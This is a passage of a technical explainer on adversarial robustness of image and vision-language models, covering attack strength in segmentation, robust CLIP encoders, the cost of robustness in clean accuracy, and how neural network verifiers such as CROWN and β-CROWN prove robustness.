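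Li, Chen and Hu also tested their robust backbone on panoptic segmentation, which also separates one object from the next, and again found that an earlier study had used too weak an attack. That attack left an undefended model with a panoptic quality of 12.3 out of 100, while theirs left it with 1.5. The earlier study's defended model scored 15.9 under the weaker attack, 3.6 more than the undefended one. With the robust backbone, the same type of model scored 20.6 under the stronger attack. The earlier team had not released its defended model, so Li, Chen and Hu could not re-test it, but it would presumably have scored below 15.9 under the stronger attack.

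Shared tests would make such mistakes less likely. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) runs the same attacks and natural corruptions on many published segmentation and detection models. However, some of its results use a single-step attack, which is too weak on its own to establish robustness.

### Models that combine images and text

Many models that answer questions about pictures process the pictures with the image encoder from CLIP, which turns each one into a list of numbers. An attacker can change a picture slightly to make such a model describe something that isn't there or repeat a sentence the attacker chose.

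*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists two ways to make the encoder robust. TeCoA trains it to match attacked images with the right captions, while FARE uses no labels or captions at all. FARE keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and trains a new one, φ, to make this quantity small:

max over δ in S of ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖²

The new encoder learns to give an attacked image nearly the same numbers that the original encoder gave the clean version. Because the numbers still represent the same things, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the part that handles language.

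McDonald and colleagues list results for three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, under attacks of 4/255. The caption score isn't a percentage.

| Image encoder | Captions (COCO) | Questions about pictures (VQAv2) | Questions about text in pictures (TextVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary CLIP | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 31.0 | 23.0 | 9.1 |
| Delta2 | 95.4 | 61.0 | 32.4 |

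Delta2 comes from *Double Visual Defense*, described earlier, which also used attacked images when training LLaVA to follow instructions about pictures. In total, Delta2's training took far more compute than FARE's short additional training on ImageNet.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FARE, however, because this version was trained at 2/255 and Delta2 at 8/255. FARE may have scored low partly because the attacks were twice as large as any used in its training. Singh and colleagues' ImageNet network lost nearly half its robust accuracy in the same situation.

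Some newer methods need much less data. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) trains on 16 images per class with two attack steps of 1/255. It reports 68.9% robust accuracy at 4/255 on OxfordPets, a set of cat and dog photographs, which is surprisingly high for a budget four times the one used in training. The test used only AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, which rely on gradients, so the model may seem robust only because its gradients don't guide the attack well.

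### Forms and malware

The ℓp budgets fit worst when the input is a form or a computer program. An ℓ∞ budget lets every number change by the same amount, which is reasonable for pixels. But suppose a lender's model reads an applicant's age, country, three loan balances and total debt. A PGD attack might lower the total without changing the balances, make the applicant five months younger and change the country from France to 97% France and 3% Spain. No real application looks like that, and a simple check would reject it. A real applicant could pay off a whole loan the day before applying, but that may be a much larger change than the budget allows.

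Robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack can underestimate robustness to changes real applicants could make, because the attack includes impossible changes, so it is not an upper bound on that robustness. It can also overestimate it, because the attack misses some possible changes.

Malware detectors, which decide whether a program is harmful, have a similar problem. Changing a few bytes of a program's code at random will often stop it from working, so most small perturbations are useless to an attacker. But an attacker can often add thousands of bytes of unused data to the end of the file, a large change by any ℓp measure, without affecting what the program does.

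Adversarial training can still work on such data if the attack makes only valid changes. For the loan model, the projection step would keep age fixed, recalculate total debt after each change and switch between whole categories. For malware, the attack would choose from a list of edits that don't change what the program does. Gradients are not very useful for choosing between categories or edits, so the attack usually has to search through the options, which makes each training example slower to produce.

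The protection also depends on which edits are on the list. A detector trained against added data may still miss a program that an attacker has compressed or encrypted, and more of the same training would not fix that. So robust accuracies for two malware detectors are comparable only if both tests allowed the same edits.

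## How much ordinary accuracy does robustness cost?

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the clean accuracy of published robust models is on average about 8 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The best recent CIFAR-10 models lose much less. Researchers disagree about whether the loss could disappear entirely.

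### What VanillaBench measured

Papers on robust networks usually give clean and robust accuracy but leave out what an ordinary network would score. VanillaBench, Bunzel's comparison from 2026, supplies that number for the 186 models on RobustBench. It subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinary ("vanilla") network from that of each robust model. Bunzel used several kinds of reference:

- the best, the median and the median of the top ten on Papers with Code, a public leaderboard
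- the best ordinary model up to the year the robust model came out
- an ordinary network with the same architecture or, for 94 models, a stand-in with a similar one

The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
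| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model exaggerates how much accuracy is lost to robustness. CoCa, which holds the ImageNet record of 91.0%, was trained on a huge collection of captioned images, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no extra data. Bunzel also tried excluding ordinary models trained on extra data, but the leaderboard's extra-data labels are unreliable, and CoCa's result stayed in.

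Comparing robust and ordinary models with the same architecture is fairer, though it can understate the loss in accuracy. Many robust CIFAR-10 models were trained on millions of generated images that weren't used to train their ordinary counterparts. For ImageNet, Bunzel used scores from ordinary models trained with an older recipe, although an improved one was available.

The matched gap on CIFAR-100 is probably too large. VanillaBench puts the most robust model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its stand-in. The stand-in would then score 95.34%, which is exactly its CIFAR-10 score, so the two datasets seem to have been mixed up. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The average of 14.0 from exact matches is safer than 17.5, but it is based on only ten models.

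### An example where the conflict is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem that no classifier can solve both very accurately and robustly. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of d weak features equals the class times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

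Suppose η is 2/√d. With 10,000 weak features η is 0.02, and any one of them points to the right class only 50.8% of the time. Averaging them all shrinks the noise to 1/√d but leaves the mean at 2/√d, two standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The average therefore gives the right class 97.7% of the time. (Tsipras and colleagues use 3/√d, which gives more than 99%.)

An attacker who can shift each feature by 2η, here 0.04, turns every mean from η into −η. The average is now two standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. A shift of 0.04 hardly affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature scores 95% with or without the attack, which is 2.7 points below the clean accuracy of the classifier that uses the average.

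No way of combining the features avoids the conflict. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an example whose strong feature is right, the result looks just like an unaltered example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Examples with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as the others, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%.

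More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the exact distribution. It is still an open question whether photographs resemble this example.

### Are real images like that?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dispute the premise that a small attack can make one class look like another. They measured the ℓ∞ distance, the largest difference in any one pixel value, between images from different classes. The closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set is 54 of the 255 levels apart. Changing both images by the usual 8 levels would bring them at most 16 levels closer. The smallest distance was 24 levels on SVHN, after three faulty examples were removed, and about 46 on a subset of ImageNet classes.

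Yang and colleagues then proved that separation of this kind is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. The classifier measures how far an image is from each class and chooses the nearest. If all classes are at least 2r apart, an attack of size r leaves the image within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so the answer doesn't change. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, not from the task.

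Gaps between the photographs in a sample don't establish that whole classes are separated, because points in so many dimensions are nearly always far apart, even when the classes they come from overlap. Tsipras's own example would pass the same test. With 3,072 weak features, the attack has to change each one by only about 0.07, but in a sample of 50,000 examples, even the closest two from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some feature. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the datasets, not every image the classes could contain.

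A perfect classifier may also exist but be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size, there are problems where a fully robust classifier exists and a simple learner reaches 100% clean accuracy, but every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy. Yang's result therefore shows that the benchmarks don't prove a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but a conflict could still exist.

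### Too little data as a cause

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, dispute that the conflict would remain with unlimited data. They argue that people classify images accurately and ignore tiny changes, so a classifier can do both. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile clues that people ignore.

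Raghunathan and colleagues show that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model worse even when a perfect model exists. Suppose the right answer is a weighted sum of three inputs, with true weights of 1, 0 and 2, and the learner picks the smallest weights that fit its data. Its only example involves just the third input, so it gets that weight right and sets the other two to 0. A second example is then added, in which the first two inputs are both 1, the third is 0, and the correct answer is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 for each of the first two inputs, which improves the first weight but makes the second, previously correct, wrong. If the second input's variance is more than three times the first's, the average error rises. The problem would disappear with enough varied examples, because the learner would find all three weights.

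Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples to a limited dataset. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that it reduced clean accuracy by less as they used more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improved clean accuracy when they used very few images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it only as they added more. The two findings may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical study by Min and others in which the loss of clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks, if the attack is weak enough.

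Unlabelled images help too. The table below shows results with the self-training method used by Carmon and colleagues, in which an ordinary classifier predicts the missing labels. All the networks are WideResNet-28-10s, and the attack is PGD with 20 steps at 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| ordinary, plus 500,000 unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
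| adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| adversarial, plus 500,000 unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The half a million extra images reduced the accuracy lost to robustness from 7.9 points to 4.6. Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that in linear problems like the one above, which are easier than classifying photographs, self-training with unlimited unlabelled data eliminates the drop.

Yang's experiments also suggest that the networks generalize poorly to new images. An adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for an ordinary network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised one network's clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 it did little for clean accuracy, and the best result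 was still more than seven points below ordinary training.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the threat model. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained against rotations of up to 30 degrees and small image shifts, robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### Choosing a balance with TRADES

A developer can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, introduced by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, splits robust error into two parts. Some images are wrong before any attack. Others are right but so close to the boundary between classes that an attack can push them across. The loss has a term for each:

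loss = L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output for the unaltered image x, y is the correct label, and x′ is any allowed alteration of x. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is large if an attack can change the output, whether or not the original output was right. The weight β (1/λ in the paper) multiplies the second term. If the first term is 0.3 and the second is 0.2 before weighting, the second makes up 40% of the total at β = 1 and 80% at β = 6.

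Zhang and colleagues trained small networks with different weights and tested them against PGD attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST.

| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 99.4% | 92.2% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 99.3% | 95.5% |
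| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

The first gains in robustness reduce clean accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by less than two points. Raising β from 2 to 5 adds only 2.4 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 3.5. On MNIST, robustness barely reduces clean accuracy.

Training more on clean images doesn't always reduce robustness. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains networks on a mix of perturbation sizes, including zero. Using clean images more often raised a small network's accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% on clean images and from 43.5% to 44.9% at perturbation size 8/255. A larger network gained 0.4 points on clean images but lost 1.6 at 8/255.

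### Combining a robust and an ordinary network

Another approach is to run both kinds of network and mix their outputs. For each class, the mixed classifier computes:

mixed probability = (1 − α) · ordinary + α · robust

The robust network's weight α must be at least one half, because otherwise an attacker who fools the ordinary network can always override the robust network's prediction.

Suppose the robust network's weight, α, is 0.6, and an attack on a picture of a cat makes the ordinary network give 1 to dog and 0 to cat. The robust network gives 0.8 to cat and 0.1 to dog. The mixed score is 0.48 for cat and 0.46 for dog, so the answer is still right. On an unaltered picture of another cat, the robust network might wrongly give 0.5 to dog and 0.4 to cat. If the ordinary network gives 1 to cat, cat wins by 0.64 to 0.30. Mixing works when the robust network is more confident in its right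 answers than in its wrong ones.

In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in many robust networks and strengthened it. Their method adjusts the robust network's scores with a three-setting formula that makes confident answers more confident and doubtful ones less confident. Neither network needs further training. On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the robust network and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. It removed 29% of the robust network's clean errors on CIFAR-10 and 12% on ImageNet, but increased errors under attack by 5% and 3%, respectively. The method can add as little as 25% to the computation per image.

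An earlier method, from *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023), trains an additional network to detect attacks and set α for each image. With the same two networks on CIFAR-100, it gained more clean accuracy (9.99 points) but lost 3.95 points of robustness.

Bai and colleagues also compared mixing with TRADES on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Combining a network trained without attacks and a TRADES network trained with β = 6 gave a better balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness than TRADES networks trained with intermediate values of β. A TRADES network as large as the mixture did no better than one of the original size.

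But part of the improvement in the main results comes from the extra images that the ordinary networks were trained on. Mixtures are also harder to attack properly than single networks. Bai and colleagues designed stronger versions of AutoAttack for their mixtures, which makes the results more credible, but defenders have often overestimated their own defences. Mixing can't remove a true conflict between accuracy and robustness like the one in Tsipras's example, where the limit applies to every classifier.

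### Does the cost shrink with scale?

On CIFAR-10, the loss of ordinary accuracy has shrunk a lot. Bartoldson and colleagues used TRADES with β = 5, the same weight as in the last row of Zhang's table. Their best network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. These scores are 12 and 23 points higher than those of Zhang's small network, even though the attack was stronger. Larger networks and more data can therefore improve both scores. Model size matters less once there are plenty of images. Bartoldson's 79-million-parameter network had 93.11% clean accuracy, 0.6 points below the best network, which had more than four times as many parameters and a larger training set.

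Wu and colleagues' transformer has the best result so far, with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 0.6 points below the 96.4% of the ordinary network in Raghunathan's table that used extra images, and 3.7 points below the CIFAR-10 record of 99.5%. The true loss of accuracy probably lies between those two gaps, because an ordinary transformer trained on the same 50 million generated images as Wu's might well beat 96.4%.

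Robustness lowers clean accuracy more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though the usual perturbation budget is half as large. The ten most robust ImageNet models on Bunzel's list average 77.9% clean accuracy, about five points below the typical matched ordinary network. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models, the difference is a little over two points. As with robust accuracy, the larger number of classes is probably part of the reason, since the average drop in clean accuracy among exact matches is nearly twice as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

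The ImageNet gap is narrowing too. The average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the record for ordinary models rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. Some of that progress may come from better architectures rather than a weaker trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. Training for provable robustness usually reduces accuracy even more.

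Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. If ordinary networks get every attacked image wrong, Wu's transformer makes fewer mistakes overall than even the 99.5% record holder when more than about 5% of images are attacked. On the same assumption, the most robust ImageNet model on Bunzel's list, with 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy, breaks even with a typical matched network when about 6.5% of images are attacked, and with the ImageNet record holder at 16%. Few systems face attacks that often, so the case for a robust model usually depends on a successful attack doing far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

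## How do neural network verifiers work, and why does their cost grow so fast?

When a verifier's guaranteed ranges are too wide to prove anything, it can narrow them by splitting the query into cases, but each neuron it splits can double the number of cases.

To prove that an image is robust, a verifier usually subtracts another label's score from the correct label's score. If the difference stays above zero for every allowed change to the image, none of those changes can make the network predict the other label. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each image needs nine such proofs.

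A much smaller example is enough to show the methods. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two neurons that feed one output:

output = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The task is to prove that the output stays below 2.5, which is true because the highest possible output is 2.

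### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation works out the range of each neuron from the ranges in the layer before. If those ranges run from l to u, and the layer has weights W and biases b, the new ranges are:

new l = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

new u = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Raising an input with a negative weight lowers the output, so the new lower bound uses the old upper bound wherever a weight is negative.

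In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2. After the ReLUs, both range from 0 to 2, so the output is between 0 and 4. The proof fails because 4 is above 2.5.

An output of 4 would need x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to both equal 2. But x₁ + x₂ is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then x₁ − x₂ is 0. Intervals lose this connection because they describe each neuron separately. The error usually grows with depth, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. However, intervals take little more computation than running the network a few times, so they are also practical as part of a training loss.

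### Linear bounds

A method called CROWN keeps track of these connections by bounding each neuron with a formula instead of a pair of numbers. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, and that range includes zero, its ReLU lies between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through zero with slope α. A neuron whose range does not include zero needs no approximation, because it is either always on, with ReLU(z) = z, or always off, with an output of 0. Only undecided neurons, which could be on or off, loosen the bounds.

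Both neurons in the example are undecided, with l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives:

output ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which brings the upper bound down from 4 to 3. That is closer, but still above 2.5.

In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and works backward, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines until only a linear formula in the inputs is left. The formula's maximum over the allowed inputs is easy to calculate. But the lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first find these bounds for every hidden neuron, often by running the same backward calculation from each layer.

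### Choosing better slopes

Every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so the verifier can search for the slopes that give the best bound. α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (2020), does this with gradient steps. It can stop after any number of steps and still have a sound bound.

Suppose the verifier must prove that the example's output stays above −0.5. With α = 1, the lower lines add up to 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, so this bound is too low to prove the property. With α = 0, they add up to 0, which proves it.

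The slopes don't affect the upper bound here, because both ReLUs have positive weights in the output and so the upper bound uses only the upper lines. In deeper networks, upper bounds also use the lower lines where weights are negative. *Fast and Complete* reports that a complete verifier using α-CROWN's bounds was up to five times faster than the best earlier verifiers.

No other straight lines would bring the example's upper bound below 3, as long as each line covers one neuron over its whole range. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each ReLU outputs 1, but its upper line allows 1.5. To get a tighter bound, the verifier has to split the query or analyze several neurons together.

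### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits the query into one case where an undecided neuron is on and another where it is off. In each case that neuron's ReLU is linear, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it. The verifier then computes new bounds for each case and splits again wherever they are still too loose.

| Case | Upper bound on the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no splits | x₁ + 2 ≤ 3 | split the first neuron |
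| first neuron off | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2 | proved |
| first neuron on | x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | split the second neuron |
| both neurons on | 2x₁ ≤ 2 | proved |
| first on, second off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | proved |

The three proved cases cover every input, so the output is always below 2.5. Two neurons have four on-off combinations, but the verifier needed only three cases because, with the first neuron off, it could prove the bound without splitting on the second.

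If the task had been to prove that the output stays below 1.5, the proof would have failed in the case with both neurons on, with no neurons left to split. The verifier could then have returned the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, which gives an output of 2, as a counterexample. Branch and bound is complete because splitting eventually leads to either a proof or a counterexample.

Each case also comes with a condition on the inputs, such as x₁ + x₂ < 0 when the first neuron is off. CROWN alone cannot use these conditions. Older verifiers passed them to a linear programming solver, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under linear conditions but is slow and hard to run on a GPU.

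Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the conditions in bound propagation. Suppose a network's output, when its first neuron is off, is at most 2x₁ + x₂. Over all inputs this can reach 3, but only at x₁ = x₂ = 1, which breaks the condition x₁ + x₂ < 0. For any β of 0 or more, the condition implies:

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂)

With β = 1, the right-hand side is x₁, so the bound falls from 3 to 1. The verifier optimizes β with gradient steps, as it does α. If a case's conditions contradict each other, raising β lowers the bound without limit, which shows that no input belongs to the case. CROWN can detect these empty cases only with a separate solver, so CROWN and splitting alone do not make a complete verifier.

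Wang and colleagues tested the method, called β-CROWN, on 100 queries about a small CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each. The table gives averages per query.

| Verifier | Time | Cases examined | Unsolved queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear programming | 2,368 seconds | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN, same rule for choosing neurons | 226 seconds | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, better rule | 118 seconds | 208,018 | 3% |

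β-CROWN examined about 500 times as many cases as the older verifier but spent less than a thousandth of a second on each, compared with more than two seconds. Part of that difference comes from hardware, because the older verifier ran on CPUs. The better rule tries out a few promising neurons before choosing which one to split, and it nearly halved the time.

### Why the number of cases can explode

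With k undecided neurons, there are up to 2^k on/off combinations. Ten can give 1,024 combinations, and thirty can give more than a billion. In the worst case, doubling a verifier's speed lets it handle only one more undecided neuron in the same time.

A larger perturbation budget usually increases k, because wider ranges are more likely to include zero. If the example allowed x₁ only between 0.5 and 1, and x₂ only between −0.25 and 0.25, both sums would always be positive, so both neurons would be on and the bound would be exact without splitting. Larger networks also tend to have more undecided neurons, partly because they have more neurons overall and partly because errors in the ranges build up over more layers.

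Even a better verifier probably can't avoid this growth on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method always finds one in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. In verification, the solution is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network on it.

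The proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Each condition requires at least one of three statements to hold, such as "A is true, B is false or C is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition.

The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a statement that a variable is false, the network uses 1 minus that input. It then checks a condition with statements q₁, q₂ and q₃ using a single ReLU:

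y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

If all three statements are false, y is 0. If at least one is true, y is exactly 1, because the ReLU turns any negative number into 0. The output is the sum of the y values, so with n conditions it can reach n only if some input satisfies them all. A verifier that could quickly determine whether the output can reach n could therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

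The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so the proof needs a way to exclude them. One way is to require that ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) equals ½ for every input x, which is true only at 0 and 1. (The published proof uses a similar pair of ReLUs but allows a range of values that also admits inputs such as 0.5. Requiring an exact value corrects this slip.)

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and trained networks are often easier to verify. Many of their neurons are always on or always off near a given input, and many cases can be settled after a few splits. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, takes advantage of this by delaying splits. It temporarily lets some ReLUs hold wrong values, tries to repair them by adjusting other values, and splits a neuron only if repeated repairs fail. It proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with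 300 ReLUs each, although 300 undecided neurons could in principle mean about 10^90 cases. But as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, Reluplex can need exponentially many splits in the worst case.

### Memory

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. To run α-CROWN, a GPU has to store the network's weights, the coefficients of the linear bounds and the slopes α. Branch and bound needs more memory because each case has its own slopes, and the verifier processes thousands of cases at once to make good use of the GPU.

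*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) measured this on a small MNIST network whose weights take up 1.5 MB. Memory use peaked at about 1.5 GB with 4,096 cases at once, nearly all of it for slopes, and at 212 MB with 512 cases. Each additional case therefore takes about 0.37 MB, a quarter of the size of the weights. Running fewer cases at once saves memory but makes less use of the GPU.

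Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tried two ways of dividing the work between two GPUs, both borrowed from the training of large models. In one, each GPU stores half of the weights and fetches the rest of a layer's weights just before using them. The bounds are identical to those computed on one GPU. On networks with thousands of neurons per layer, this method cut peak memory per GPU by 34–39% when the verifier only computed bounds.

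During branch and bound on the small MNIST network, it raised peak memory by 4 MB because the network had little weight storage to save. It also did not help on a larger CIFAR-100 network, which had 95 MB of weights but more than 4 GB of slopes.

The other way splits the coefficients of the linear bounds as well. It cut peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB on a network with one extremely wide hidden layer. In deeper networks, however, it uses interval bounds for some neurons. On a six-layer MNIST network, the final bounds moved by more than 700, which almost certainly makes them too loose to prove anything useful.

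Giving each GPU different cases looks more promising for branch and bound, because it would divide the slopes among the GPUs. But every GPU would then need a full copy of the weights, so verifying very large networks may require dividing the weights as well.

### Tighter bounds and fewer steps

Verifiers can reduce splitting by bounding several neurons together. In the example, the joint bound ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 2 immediately proves the property. To find it, the verifier can compute a bound for each of the four on-off combinations and keep the highest. This takes at least as much work as splitting in such a small network, but in a larger one the verifier can reuse the joint bound in every later case.

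PRIMA, a verifier that uses bounds of this kind, certified far more images than plain CROWN in tests by Wang and colleagues. They also ran β-CROWN as an incomplete verifier by stopping it early and counting only the images it had already proved robust. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 images, with the average time per image in brackets.

| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper bound from attacks |
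|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8% (3 s) | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7 s) | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 35.9% (4 s) | 44.6% (13 s) | 46.3% (7 s) | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1% (43 s) | 48.3% (176 s) | 51.6% (15 s) | 55.0% |

On these networks, splitting many cases quickly worked better than spending longer on joint bounds. A verifier can also combine the two methods if it carefully selects which neurons to bound jointly.

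In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) added joint bounds on only two or three neurons at a time to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Two neurons need 4 new bounds, three need 20 and four would need 72, so larger groups quickly require too much computation. With a limit of just under four hours per query, Marabou solved 301 of 344 queries about small MNIST networks, compared with 202 without joint bounds. When it computed joint bounds for nearly all neurons, it solved only 94 because computing the bounds took so long.

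Joint bounds aren't always worth computing, even for a few neurons. Dozens of easier queries took longer with them because the ordinary bounds were already good enough. On one of the six networks, using nearly all neurons worked best. It solved all 36 queries, while the selective method solved 29.

Cutting planes are extra linear conditions that rule out combinations the relaxed problem would otherwise allow. Suppose a verifier has shown that two neurons can't both be on if the property fails. It can then add the condition s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1, where each s is 1 if its neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The relaxed problem also allows fractions, and the new condition excludes pairs that sum to more than 1, such as 0.8 for both neurons. This can tighten the bounds even when the verifier has split neither neuron. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe BICCOS, a method that derives such conditions from finished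 branches and adds them at the start of the search, but they do not measure how much time it saves.

A verifier can also save time by computing bounds less often. Branch and bound normally recomputes them after every split, but *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that splits several neurons at once. The method estimates how many splits the proof will need from how fast the bound has been improving. If the estimate is too high, it searches back for the earliest point at which the proof works.

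On five small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it took 17–29% less time on average than α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines the two methods described above. In the worst case it took 16.7% longer. Ren and colleagues ran everything on CPUs, and the savings may be smaller on a GPU, which can process thousands of cases in parallel.

### Reusing work between queries

Many tasks require a series of similar proofs about the same network. For example, to find the largest perturbation budget at which an image is robust, a verifier tests one budget after another, usually starting from scratch each time.

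*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) saves conflicts, which are combinations of on and off neurons that the verifier has already ruled out. In the running example, the verifier found that the output cannot reach 2.5 when the first neuron is off. That remains true if the inputs have a smaller range, so the verifier can skip that case in a later query with a smaller range. But if both inputs could run from −2 to 2, the output could get close to 4 with the first neuron off. A saved conflict is therefore safe to reuse only if the old query already allowed every input and violation that the new one allows.

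The benefit depended on the task:

- When searching for the largest safe budget on MNIST images, the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images solved rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.
- On queries about a spacecraft docking system, where the verifier divided the input range into smaller parts, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. This leaves out 189 of the 680 queries, which needed no dividing and so had nothing to reuse.
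- When looking for a small set of pixels that fixes a traffic-sign classifier's answer, only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts to reuse. For those, the average set shrank from 848.5 pixels to 844.2.

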